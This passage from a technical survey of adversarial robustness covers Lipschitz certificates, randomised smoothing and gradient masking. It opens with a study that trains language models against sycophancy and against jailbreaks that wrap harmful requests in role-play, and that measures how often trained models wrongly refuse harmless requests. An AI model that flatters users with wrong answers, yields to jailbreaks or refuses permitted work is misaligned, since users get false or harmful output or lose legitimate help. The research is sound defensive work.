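For a language model, the perturbed copy can be the same request with irrelevant text around it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this on sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, for example by choosing a wrong answer that the user says they prefer. Jailbreaks often wrap a harmful request in a role-play or hide it among harmless ones.

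Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work on biased reasoning. It has three steps:

1. Give the model the plain prompt and record its response.
2. Add the irrelevant text to the prompt.
3. Train the model to produce the recorded response to the longer prompt.

The jailbreak data included only requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. This filter is necessary because the method copies the model's response to the plain prompt, whether or not that response is right.

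A second method, activation consistency training, matches the model's internal state instead of its words. It penalises the squared distance between the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) for the wrapped and plain prompts, but only over the text that ends both prompts. An experiment without training supported the idea. Replacing the activations for a sycophantic prompt with those for the plain one raised the rate at which a small model, Gemma 2 2B, avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

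Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions before training, 79.5% after output matching and 80.1% after activation matching. Its accuracy on the plain questions rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and improved to 89.2% after output matching and 86.7% after activation matching, with a small loss of accuracy on plain questions.

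Output matching was much stronger on jailbreaks. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from the ClearHarm and WildguardTest test sets, and how often it answered harmless requests that look harmful, from XSTest and WildJailbreak. "Older responses" means training on a previous model's responses instead of the model's own.

| Model and training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (harmless) |
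|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Output matching | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Activation matching | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
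| Older responses | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

Output matching made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Irpan and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of training settings, and expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals. The two harmless test sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

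The comparison with older responses matters because a model can learn to refuse jailbreaks from any good set of refusals. Training on the model's own responses gave Gemma 3 27B a better balance between blocking attacks and avoiding unnecessary refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the older responses blocked somewhat fewer attacks but caused fewer unnecessary refusals. The clearer advantage of the model's own responses is that they stay up to date. In the sycophancy experiment, training Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on plain questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

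Irpan and colleagues tracked the distance between activations and the match between outputs in Gemma 3 4B. Output matching increased the distance between activations, and activation matching hardly improved the match between outputs. Penalising one measure of change can therefore leave another unchanged or make it worse.

These experiments drew the added text from a fixed set of wrappers. The jailbreak tests included some wrappers that were absent from training, but no attacker searched for new ones against the trained models. The results are therefore closer to accuracy under corruptions chosen in advance than to accuracy under a worst-case attack.

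## Bounding sensitivity everywhere with Lipschitz constraints

Gradient and consistency penalties make a network less sensitive at and near its training inputs, but they guarantee nothing about other inputs. A Lipschitz constraint instead limits how much the scores can change between any two inputs. If the limit L is valid, one run of the network is enough to calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the decision.

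### The certificate for several classes

This distance is called a certificate. With two classes it is |s(x)|/L. With more classes, L usually limits the change in the whole list of scores F(x):

‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

Let y be the predicted class and j any other class. If a perturbation changes their scores by a and b, the gap between them changes by a − b. The constraint requires a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂². For a given a² + b², the gap changes most when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the change is then √2 times √(a² + b²). No perturbation can therefore shrink the gap by more than √2·L‖δ‖₂, so the decision is safe within a radius of

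margin / (√2·L).

In the cat-and-fox example, where "cat" scored 7.1 and "fox" scored 6.8, the certified radius for L = 1 is 0.3/√2, or about 0.212. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers "cat" by 0.15 and raises "fox" by 0.15, so both scores become 6.95. For an lp norm, 2^(1/q) replaces √2, where lq is the dual norm. This factor is 2 for l∞ and 1 for l1.

A large margin says little about robustness unless the Lipschitz constant L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

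*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to networks that assign a class to every pixel. Each pixel has its own certified radius. An l2 perturbation that changes the classes of several pixels must be at least as long as the square root of the sum of their squared radii. If two pixels have radii of 0.3 and 0.4, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change both. Adding up the squared radii, starting with the smallest, gives an upper limit on how many pixels a perturbation of a given length can change. The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for a street photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

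### The product of the layers

The usual way to find a valid L is to multiply together limits on how much each layer can stretch distances. If one layer stretches them by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the limit is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. ReLU has a limit of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

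The product is often far too large, because it is calculated as if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 3. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but the two layers together multiply both coordinates by only 0.3. The bound is therefore 30 times too large, which makes every certificate 30 times too small.

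Finding the exact constant is much harder. In a two-layer ReLU network with one score, the gradient is the sum of fixed vectors, one from each active hidden unit. The Lipschitz constant is the greatest length this sum can have for any input. With 100 hidden units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active units, more than 10³⁰. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, notes that the problem is NP-hard even with two layers. An efficient general method would therefore also solve a large class of other problems for which no efficient method is known.

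Researchers therefore design networks for which the product of spectral norms is a good estimate. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. For a chain of orthogonal matrices, the true Lipschitz constant and the product of spectral norms are both 1. Keeping every spectral norm at or below 1 also gives a valid bound, but the layers may then shrink the differences between classes. If each of 32 layers multiplies a difference by 0.9, only about 3% of it remains.

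### Three ways to constrain the weights

A penalty can pull each weight matrix towards orthogonality. Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-workers introduced in 2017, add

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

to the training loss for each layer, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty alone changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 in four steps.

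But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality at every update, and taking many corrective steps each time takes too much computation, so the matrices are only approximately orthogonal. Small errors multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 4.8, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 would be invalid.

Parameterisation satisfies the constraint exactly, at least in exact arithmetic. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weights that the layer uses. One formula is

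W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where exp is the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … for a matrix A. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has zeros on its diagonal and −a and a elsewhere, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Every θ therefore gives an orthogonal W, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ without any constraint.

The drawback is the computation needed to evaluate the formula, and differentiate through it, at every training step. Convolutions are harder still because the constraint applies to the whole operation, not just to its small table of weights. Some methods use a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. The convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are, but each such layer then needs Fourier transforms, even after training.

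A third approach optimises directly over the set of orthogonal matrices. An ordinary gradient step from an orthogonal matrix X usually leaves this set, so the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set and multiplies X by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the product is too.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made this fast enough for networks with billions of parameters. Large networks need small updates, so Δ is usually small and a few terms of the series for exp(Δ) are enough. For the smallest updates they use I + Δ + Δ²/2, which stretches lengths by at most about two parts in ten million. Because these errors accumulate, Hu et al. replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

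Nobody has found a way to apply this optimisation directly to convolutions, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Instead, it combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one position up, down, left or right. Shifting with wrap-around only rearranges the numbers, so it preserves l2 distances exactly. The researchers prove that the only single-channel convolutions that do this are such shifts, with or without their signs reversed. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier convolutional network with 86 million parameters.

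### Training for larger margins

A network can satisfy the limit L = 1 and still have margins too small to give useful certificates, so training must enlarge the margins while keeping L = 1.

One suitable loss is max(0, √2·Lε − M), where M is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. It is zero when the network classifies the input correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Another method, GloRo, adds a class that means "not certified". This class's score is the second-highest original score plus √2·Lε, so the predicted class scores higher exactly when the certified radius exceeds ε.

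If L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the extra class in the cat-and-fox example scores 6.8 + 0.2 = 7.0, so "cat" wins with 7.1. If ε = 72/255, the extra class scores 7.2 and wins, so the decision is not certified at that radius. Ordinary cross-entropy training on all the classes, including the extra one, rewards certified correct answers.

If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, the decision boundary must pass between them, so their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. The loss determines which images get the larger radii. The AOL network, for example, has a clean accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10, and 49.0% of its test images are correct with a certified radius of at least 108/255. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters has a higher clean accuracy, 85.0%, but only 43.3% of its test images are correct with a certified radius that large.

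### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. As *LiST* (2026) explains, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The certified radius can be smaller than the true one, and an attack can miss an adversarial example.

The table gives results for LipNeXt. All radii are l2 distances, and some networks also trained on images from a generative model.

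| Data set | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
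| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a second network of the same size for larger radii. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0%.

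The improvement at the smaller radius is modest. BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, although it used generated images, which LipNeXt did not. LipNeXt kept improving as it was made larger. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

These radii are small. An l2 distance of 36/255 allows one pixel value to change by 36 brightness levels, but if all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can move by only 0.65 of a level. The common l∞ attack of 8/255 can move every value by eight levels, so the certificates give little information about robustness to that attack.

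For two smaller networks, the share of decisions certified as robust was lower than the share that attacks failed to change. Tobler, Syeda and Murray certified 95.74% of an MNIST network's decisions at a radius of 0.3, and attacks failed to change 97.46%. The gap was much larger for a CIFAR-10 network that Murray (2026) tested at a radius of 0.141 in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certificate covered 46.1% of decisions and attacks changed at least 33.4%, which left 20.5% neither certified nor changed. Murray attributes this gap mainly to a loose Lipschitz bound.

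Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They don't state the norm or size of the attack, so we can't tell how loose LipNeXt's certificates are by comparing its certified accuracies with this figure.

### What constrained ReLU networks can represent

Constraining each layer is stricter than constraining the whole network, so it could exclude useful functions. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the layer that produces x and −x and the layer that adds the results each have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2. No ReLU network whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 can represent |x| exactly, which was one reason researchers tried other activation functions.

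In November 2026, Goujon proved that ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 can nevertheless approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as closely as desired. The result holds on any closed and bounded set of inputs, for any number of inputs and outputs, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. A month earlier, Brau and colleagues had described the case of several outputs as unknown.

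The proof has three main steps:

1. Choose enough sample inputs xᵢ to cover the set closely. A network that sends each xᵢ close to the desired output yᵢ is then close everywhere, because neither the network nor the target function can change quickly between samples.
2. Represent each sample as the pair (xᵢ, 0), and move it to (0, yᵢ) in J small turns. Each turn shrinks the pair by a factor of cos(π/2J), so the final output is yᵢ times cos(π/2J)ᴶ.
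3. Approximate each turn with a long series of simple operations that a constrained ReLU network can perform. Each operation rotates the coordinates, caps one of them at a maximum value and rotates them back.

The shrinkage in the second step becomes negligible as the number of turns grows. The remaining factor is 0.50 for J = 2, 0.88 for J = 10 and 0.99 for J = 100.

The theorem sets no limit on a network's depth or width, and the construction may need a very deep network. The theorem also doesn't show that training can find suitable weights. Constrained ReLU networks may therefore still perform worse in practice, even though large enough ones can express the functions they need.

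### Why attention has no global constant

The layer-by-layer approach fails for the attention layers in transformers. In these layers, each token's output is a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens, so the input affects both the values and their weights.

A small case shows the problem. Take two tokens, each a single number, and set all the learned weights to 1. Let the first token be 0 and the second t. Both dot products with the first token are 0, so its output is the plain average, t/2. If the first token increases slightly, the weight on the second token rises at a rate of t/4. That token's value is t, so this shift in weight changes the output at a rate of t²/4. Adding the direct effect of the first token gives a total slope of

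½ + t²/4.

The slope is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no single L covers all inputs. A finite L exists if the tokens stay within a fixed range, but it can be very large.

One alternative replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens. This version has a Lipschitz constant, but the known bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer, also replaces layer normalisation, whose slope grows without limit as the variation within a token approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

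### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a Lipschitz function without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs an existing classifier on each copy and chooses the most common class. The certificate applies to this procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original classifier chooses a given class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. A small change in x changes p(x) only slightly, because the noisy copies still fall in mostly the same region. If Ψ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, then Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier.

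The limit is reached when the original classifier has a flat decision boundary. If x is at distance r from the boundary, a noisy copy of x stays on the same side with probability Ψ(r/σ), so Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) equals r/σ, which changes by exactly 1/σ per unit of distance.

If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common classes, the gap between Ψ⁻¹(p_A) and Ψ⁻¹(p_B) can shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance. The certified radius is therefore

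(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.64.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them from samples and accepts a small chance of a false certificate, for example 0.1%. At that level, if all of 100 noisy copies get the same class, the best lower bound on p_A is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 3.2σ. Certifying a large radius therefore takes many samples, and according to Hu and colleagues, most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images.

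*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a local linear approximation of the network, which makes certification almost ten times faster. Lipschitz networks still take much less computation to certify. For segmentation, Massena and colleagues found them about 600 times faster to certify than smoothed networks, with comparable certificates.

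Methods that use noise do better at large radii on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5, with 72.3% clean accuracy. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is lower even at a smaller radius, at 22.4%, but its certificate has no sampling error and takes a single run.

### Certificates for edits to text

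A certificate for text needs a distance that counts edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate how much a convolutional text classifier's scores can change per edit, and train classifiers for which this limit is 1. A certified radius of 1.7 protects against only one edit, because edits come in whole numbers.

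On AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, their method certified correct answers for 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. It needs one run per text and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. But the guarantee covers very few edits, and rewording a text can easily take more than two.

*CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses smoothing, randomly changing the text rather than adding Gaussian noise. It uses the smoothed classifier's lead over the other classes to work out how many edits the prediction can withstand. In its bound, the worst case is always that every edit is a replacement.

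### When a certifier is wrong

An error in computing the Lipschitz bound L can invalidate a certificate. Many programs find spectral norms with power iteration, which gives too low a value if it stops early. L is then too small, and the certified radius, which is calculated by dividing by L, is too large.

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a weight matrix M from above. It starts with A = M and repeatedly replaces A with AᵀA. Each replacement squares the singular values, so the largest increasingly dominates the Frobenius norm. After n rounds, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm of A is an upper bound on the spectral norm of M. If M has singular values of 3 and 2, its spectral norm is 3, and the bound falls from 3.61 to 3.14, 3.014 and 3.0003 over three rounds.

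Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published certifier for GloRo:

- An error in its power iteration could make L far too small when a layer had small weights. The researchers took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its decisions unchanged. The certifier then gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.
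- It certified any input for which all the scores were equal, at every radius, although the margin was zero. An attacker with access to the network could search for such inputs.
- Rounding could make L exactly zero for a network with very small weights.

They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about a program's behaviour, and used Gram iteration and exact fractions. On their MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of decisions, almost as many as the original program's 95.76%. However, computing exact norms for a CIFAR-10 network took hours.

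Even this certifier assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Murray later showed that an attacker who controls the weights can exploit this assumption. In an MNIST network, he added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, and the certified limits stay the same, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers introduce rounding errors that can change the network's decision.

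The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 370 false certificates for a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of those issued. Without tampering, the same search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii.

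Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the network as a computer runs it has no Lipschitz constant, and a larger L cannot fix this problem. Murray instead requires the margin between each pair of classes to exceed Lε + E, where L now bounds how fast that margin can change with the input and E is a proven bound on the effect of rounding throughout the neighbourhood.

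The extra term reduced the share of certified decisions from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment gave a smaller E and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. The method certified no decisions for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which is even less precise, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

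## How low measured sensitivity can hide unstable decisions

Most sensitivity measurements come without a certificate, which is a proof that a decision is stable. A network can then look insensitive for reasons unrelated to stability, such as the scale of its scores or the researcher's choice of output and inputs. Another reason is gradient masking, where gradients are small or uninformative although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that masking can be deliberate or accidental. Methods that reduce sensitivity can also cause it. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, 2020) discusses defences that minimise gradients during training and warns that a lack of useful gradients doesn't stop an attacker from finding adversarial examples.

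### Rescaled scores

Rescaling a network's scores changes its slopes but not its decisions or its ratio of margin to slope. Comparing this ratio before and after a change to the network is therefore enough to detect rescaling.

Training can also shrink the scores. Under a penalty on squared score slopes, dividing the scores by 10 divides the penalty by 100. For an input with a two-class margin of 2, it also raises the ordinary loss from 0.13 to 0.60. The ordinary loss discourages this shrinking, but a heavy enough penalty can outweigh it. A fall in the average slope is evidence of greater stability only if the margins have fallen by a smaller factor.

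### Saturated losses

Multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the score slopes steeper, but it can almost eliminate the slope of the loss. For a correctly classified input with a two-class score s, multiplying the scores by k gives the loss gradient a length of

k‖∇s‖ / (1 + eᵏˢ).

The table shows the effect when s = 2, ‖∇s‖ = 1 and the score is linear.

| Scores multiplied by | Score slope | Loss slope | Distance to the boundary |
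|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.119 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0074 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00000002 | 2 |

Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the loss gradient about 5.8 million times smaller but doesn't change any decision or any distance to the boundary.

A tiny gradient can still show an attacker which way to change each pixel. In exact arithmetic, an l∞ attack that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries works equally well on all four versions. But rounding can make the attack fail. At a score of 20, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so software that computes the gradient from 1 minus this probability gets zero for every pixel.

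Attacks on text often choose words by how much each replacement changes the predicted probability, so saturation can disrupt them too. Raina, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) on DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They divided the model's scores by a small constant, called a temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96% because no decision changed, but accuracy under TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

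To undo the effect, they chose a new temperature that made the model's confidence fit a set of labelled examples. They then attacked this recalibrated copy and tested the overconfident model on the resulting texts. The overconfident model's accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One adversarial training method seemed to raise accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 56.5%, but recalibration reduced this to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a training step that normalises gradients. Extreme underconfidence can also disrupt attacks. When a model's confidence was close to 50% on every review, its accuracy under a character-level attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Ordinary recalibration barely reduced this figure, but searching for the temperature that made the attack most successful lowered it to 22.0%.

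Measuring the slope of the difference between the two highest scores avoids saturation in the final softmax. Units inside the network can still saturate.

### CLEVER and the regions between samples

The gradient at an input gives no warning if the score steepens a short distance away. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to solve this with CLEVER, a score that estimates the stability radius from gradients sampled around the input. For an image that the network assigns to class c, and another class j, the method is:

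1. Let g be the score for c minus the score for j.
2. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 of the image, compute the gradient norm of g at each and keep the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 500 of these maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a tool of extreme-value statistics, to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which serves as an estimate of L, the Lipschitz constant of g in the neighbourhood.
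5. Divide the value of g at the image by L. If the result is more than 5, use 5.

Repeating this for every other class and taking the smallest result gives a single score for the image. Each pair of classes requires computing 512,000 gradients.

The CLEVER score would be a certificate if L were exact, but an estimate of L can be too low, which makes the score too high. Weng and colleagues compared the scores for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the l2 distances of adversarial examples that an attack had found. When the attack targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, the score exceeded the attack's distance on 25% of images, compared with 4% for two other ImageNet networks. In all these cases the score was too high, because the attack had found an adversarial example at a smaller distance.

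The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well on almost every image, but a good fit does not rule out a steep region that no sample reached. Random samples can easily miss such regions in high-dimensional spaces. When points are sampled uniformly within a distance of 5 from a CIFAR-10 image, 99.9% of them are more than 4.98 away. Attacks on one of the CIFAR-10 networks found adversarial examples at an average distance of only 0.195, so practically no samples would be that close to the image.

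### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a network for which the method fails completely. He took an ordinary, fragile classifier and rounded every input value before it entered the network:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255,

where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. This function is a staircase with 255 steps between 0 and 1. It is flat except at the jumps, so its derivative is zero at almost every point. All the sampled gradients are therefore zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible score, although the rounding hardly changes the images and the classifier is still fragile.

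A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow dealt with this objection by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. CLEVER's 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, so in practice the ramps would have to cover less than about 6 × 10⁻¹² of the range for CLEVER to have a 99% chance of missing them all. Even so, no finite number of samples is enough for every network.

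The staircase also makes finite differences unreliable. A step of 0.0001 in one pixel has a 255 × 0.0001 = 2.55% chance of crossing a jump. The table shows probe results for different step sizes if the network after the staircase is linear with a slope of 1 for this pixel.

| Step | Result of the finite difference |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 in 97.45% of cases, 39.2 in the rest |
| 0.001 | 0 in 74.5% of cases, 3.92 in the rest |
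| 0.01 | 0.78 in 45% of cases, 1.18 in the rest |
| 8/255 | always 1 |

The measured sensitivity averages 1 over random starting points for every step size, but its median is zero for the two smallest. Repeating the measurement with larger steps therefore reveals the staircase.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know that the staircase is there. Designers can apply the staircase as usual in the forward pass but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because the rounded image is close to the original. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER uses scores instead of probabilities, which avoids a saturated softmax, and computes gradients by automatic differentiation instead of finite differences.

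The researchers tested BPDA on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The average CLEVER score for the second most likely class was 0.142 without input processing, 0.102 when they reduced the images to 3 bits per colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither form of processing made the network look more robust.

This answers the objection for steps that the designer knows about and can replace, but not for steep, staircase-like functions that a network learns in its hidden layers. Goodfellow had also warned that the gradients of saturated sigmoid units inside the network can round to zero, and using the final scores doesn't prevent that. His more general objection was that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it, and gives no warning when the estimate is wrong. The Inception-v3 results support him, since a quarter of the CLEVER scores in that test were too high even though the network had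 no staircase.

### A low average with a few sensitive inputs

Suppose two networks each have a margin of 1 on each of 10,000 images, and their scores are linear near every image. Network A has a slope of 0.1 on 9,900 images and 50 on the other 100. Network B has a slope of 1 on every image.

The average slope is about 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so A looks less sensitive. But A's decision can flip at a distance of 1/50, or 0.02, on 100 of the images, whereas all of B's decisions are stable up to a distance of 1. An attacker who can move each image by up to 0.5 can change 1% of A's decisions and none of B's. Dividing A's average margin by its average slope gives 1.67, which wrongly suggests that this attacker would always fail.

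Squaring the slopes before averaging reverses the ranking, because the average squared slope is about 25 for A and 1 for B. Squared gradient penalties have this advantage, but a squared average can still hide a few steep inputs in a large enough data set. A better check is to compute the ratio of margin to slope for each image and look at the smallest values. The data set also has to be large enough to include unstable inputs. If one input in 1,000 is unstable, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none.

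Testing with random perturbations can also miss unstable decisions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random.

### Training images and test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found, using enlarged CIFAR-10 images, that gradients can be small on training images and much larger on new ones. On the training images, gradient norms no longer depended on image size, even without regularisation. The researchers suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training. Adversarial training did not remove the difference between training and new images.

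Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, gives figures for several CIFAR-10 networks. The accuracy columns show results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Gradient norm, training images | Gradient norm, test images | Accuracy under attack, training images | Accuracy under attack, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ResNet-18 | 0.0007 | 0.0680 | 0% | 0% |
| Standard, WideResNet-28 | 0.0001 | 0.2058 | 0% | 0% |
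| Jacobian penalty | 0.0234 | 0.0246 | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.0049 | 0.0204 | 61.0% | 27.5% |

On training images, the two networks with the smallest gradients are the ones that AutoAttack defeats every time. Saturation probably explains this, because both networks classify all their training images correctly and further training pushes their confidence towards 100%, where gradients shrink. On test images, the ranking is closer to what the networks' robustness would predict, and the adversarially trained network has the smallest gradient.

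Measuring sensitivity on images kept out of training avoids this problem. This matters especially for gradient penalties, because training directly reduces the penalty on the training images. In Gomes's network with a Jacobian penalty, the low sensitivity did carry over to new images, where the norm is almost the same as on the training images.

### The wrong norm or direction

Two networks can have the same sensitivity in one norm and very different sensitivities in another. Suppose each network has a linear score with a margin of 1 on an image of 10,000 pixels. Network A's score depends on a single pixel, with a slope of 1, while network B's depends on every pixel, with a slope of 0.01 for each. Both gradients have an l2 norm of 1.

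| Norm that limits the perturbation | Distance to the boundary, network A | Distance to the boundary, network B |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 1 |
| l∞ | 1 | 0.01 |
| l1 | 1 | 100 |

An l2 measurement can't distinguish the networks. An attacker can easily fool B by changing every pixel slightly, but if the attacker can change only one pixel, A is far easier to fool than B.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found l1 and l2 penalties interchangeable on less extreme networks, trained on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the slopes for different pixels behaving like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. The result covers only l2 and l∞ attacks on one kind of network, so it doesn't show that protection carries over to rotations, blur or changes of colour.

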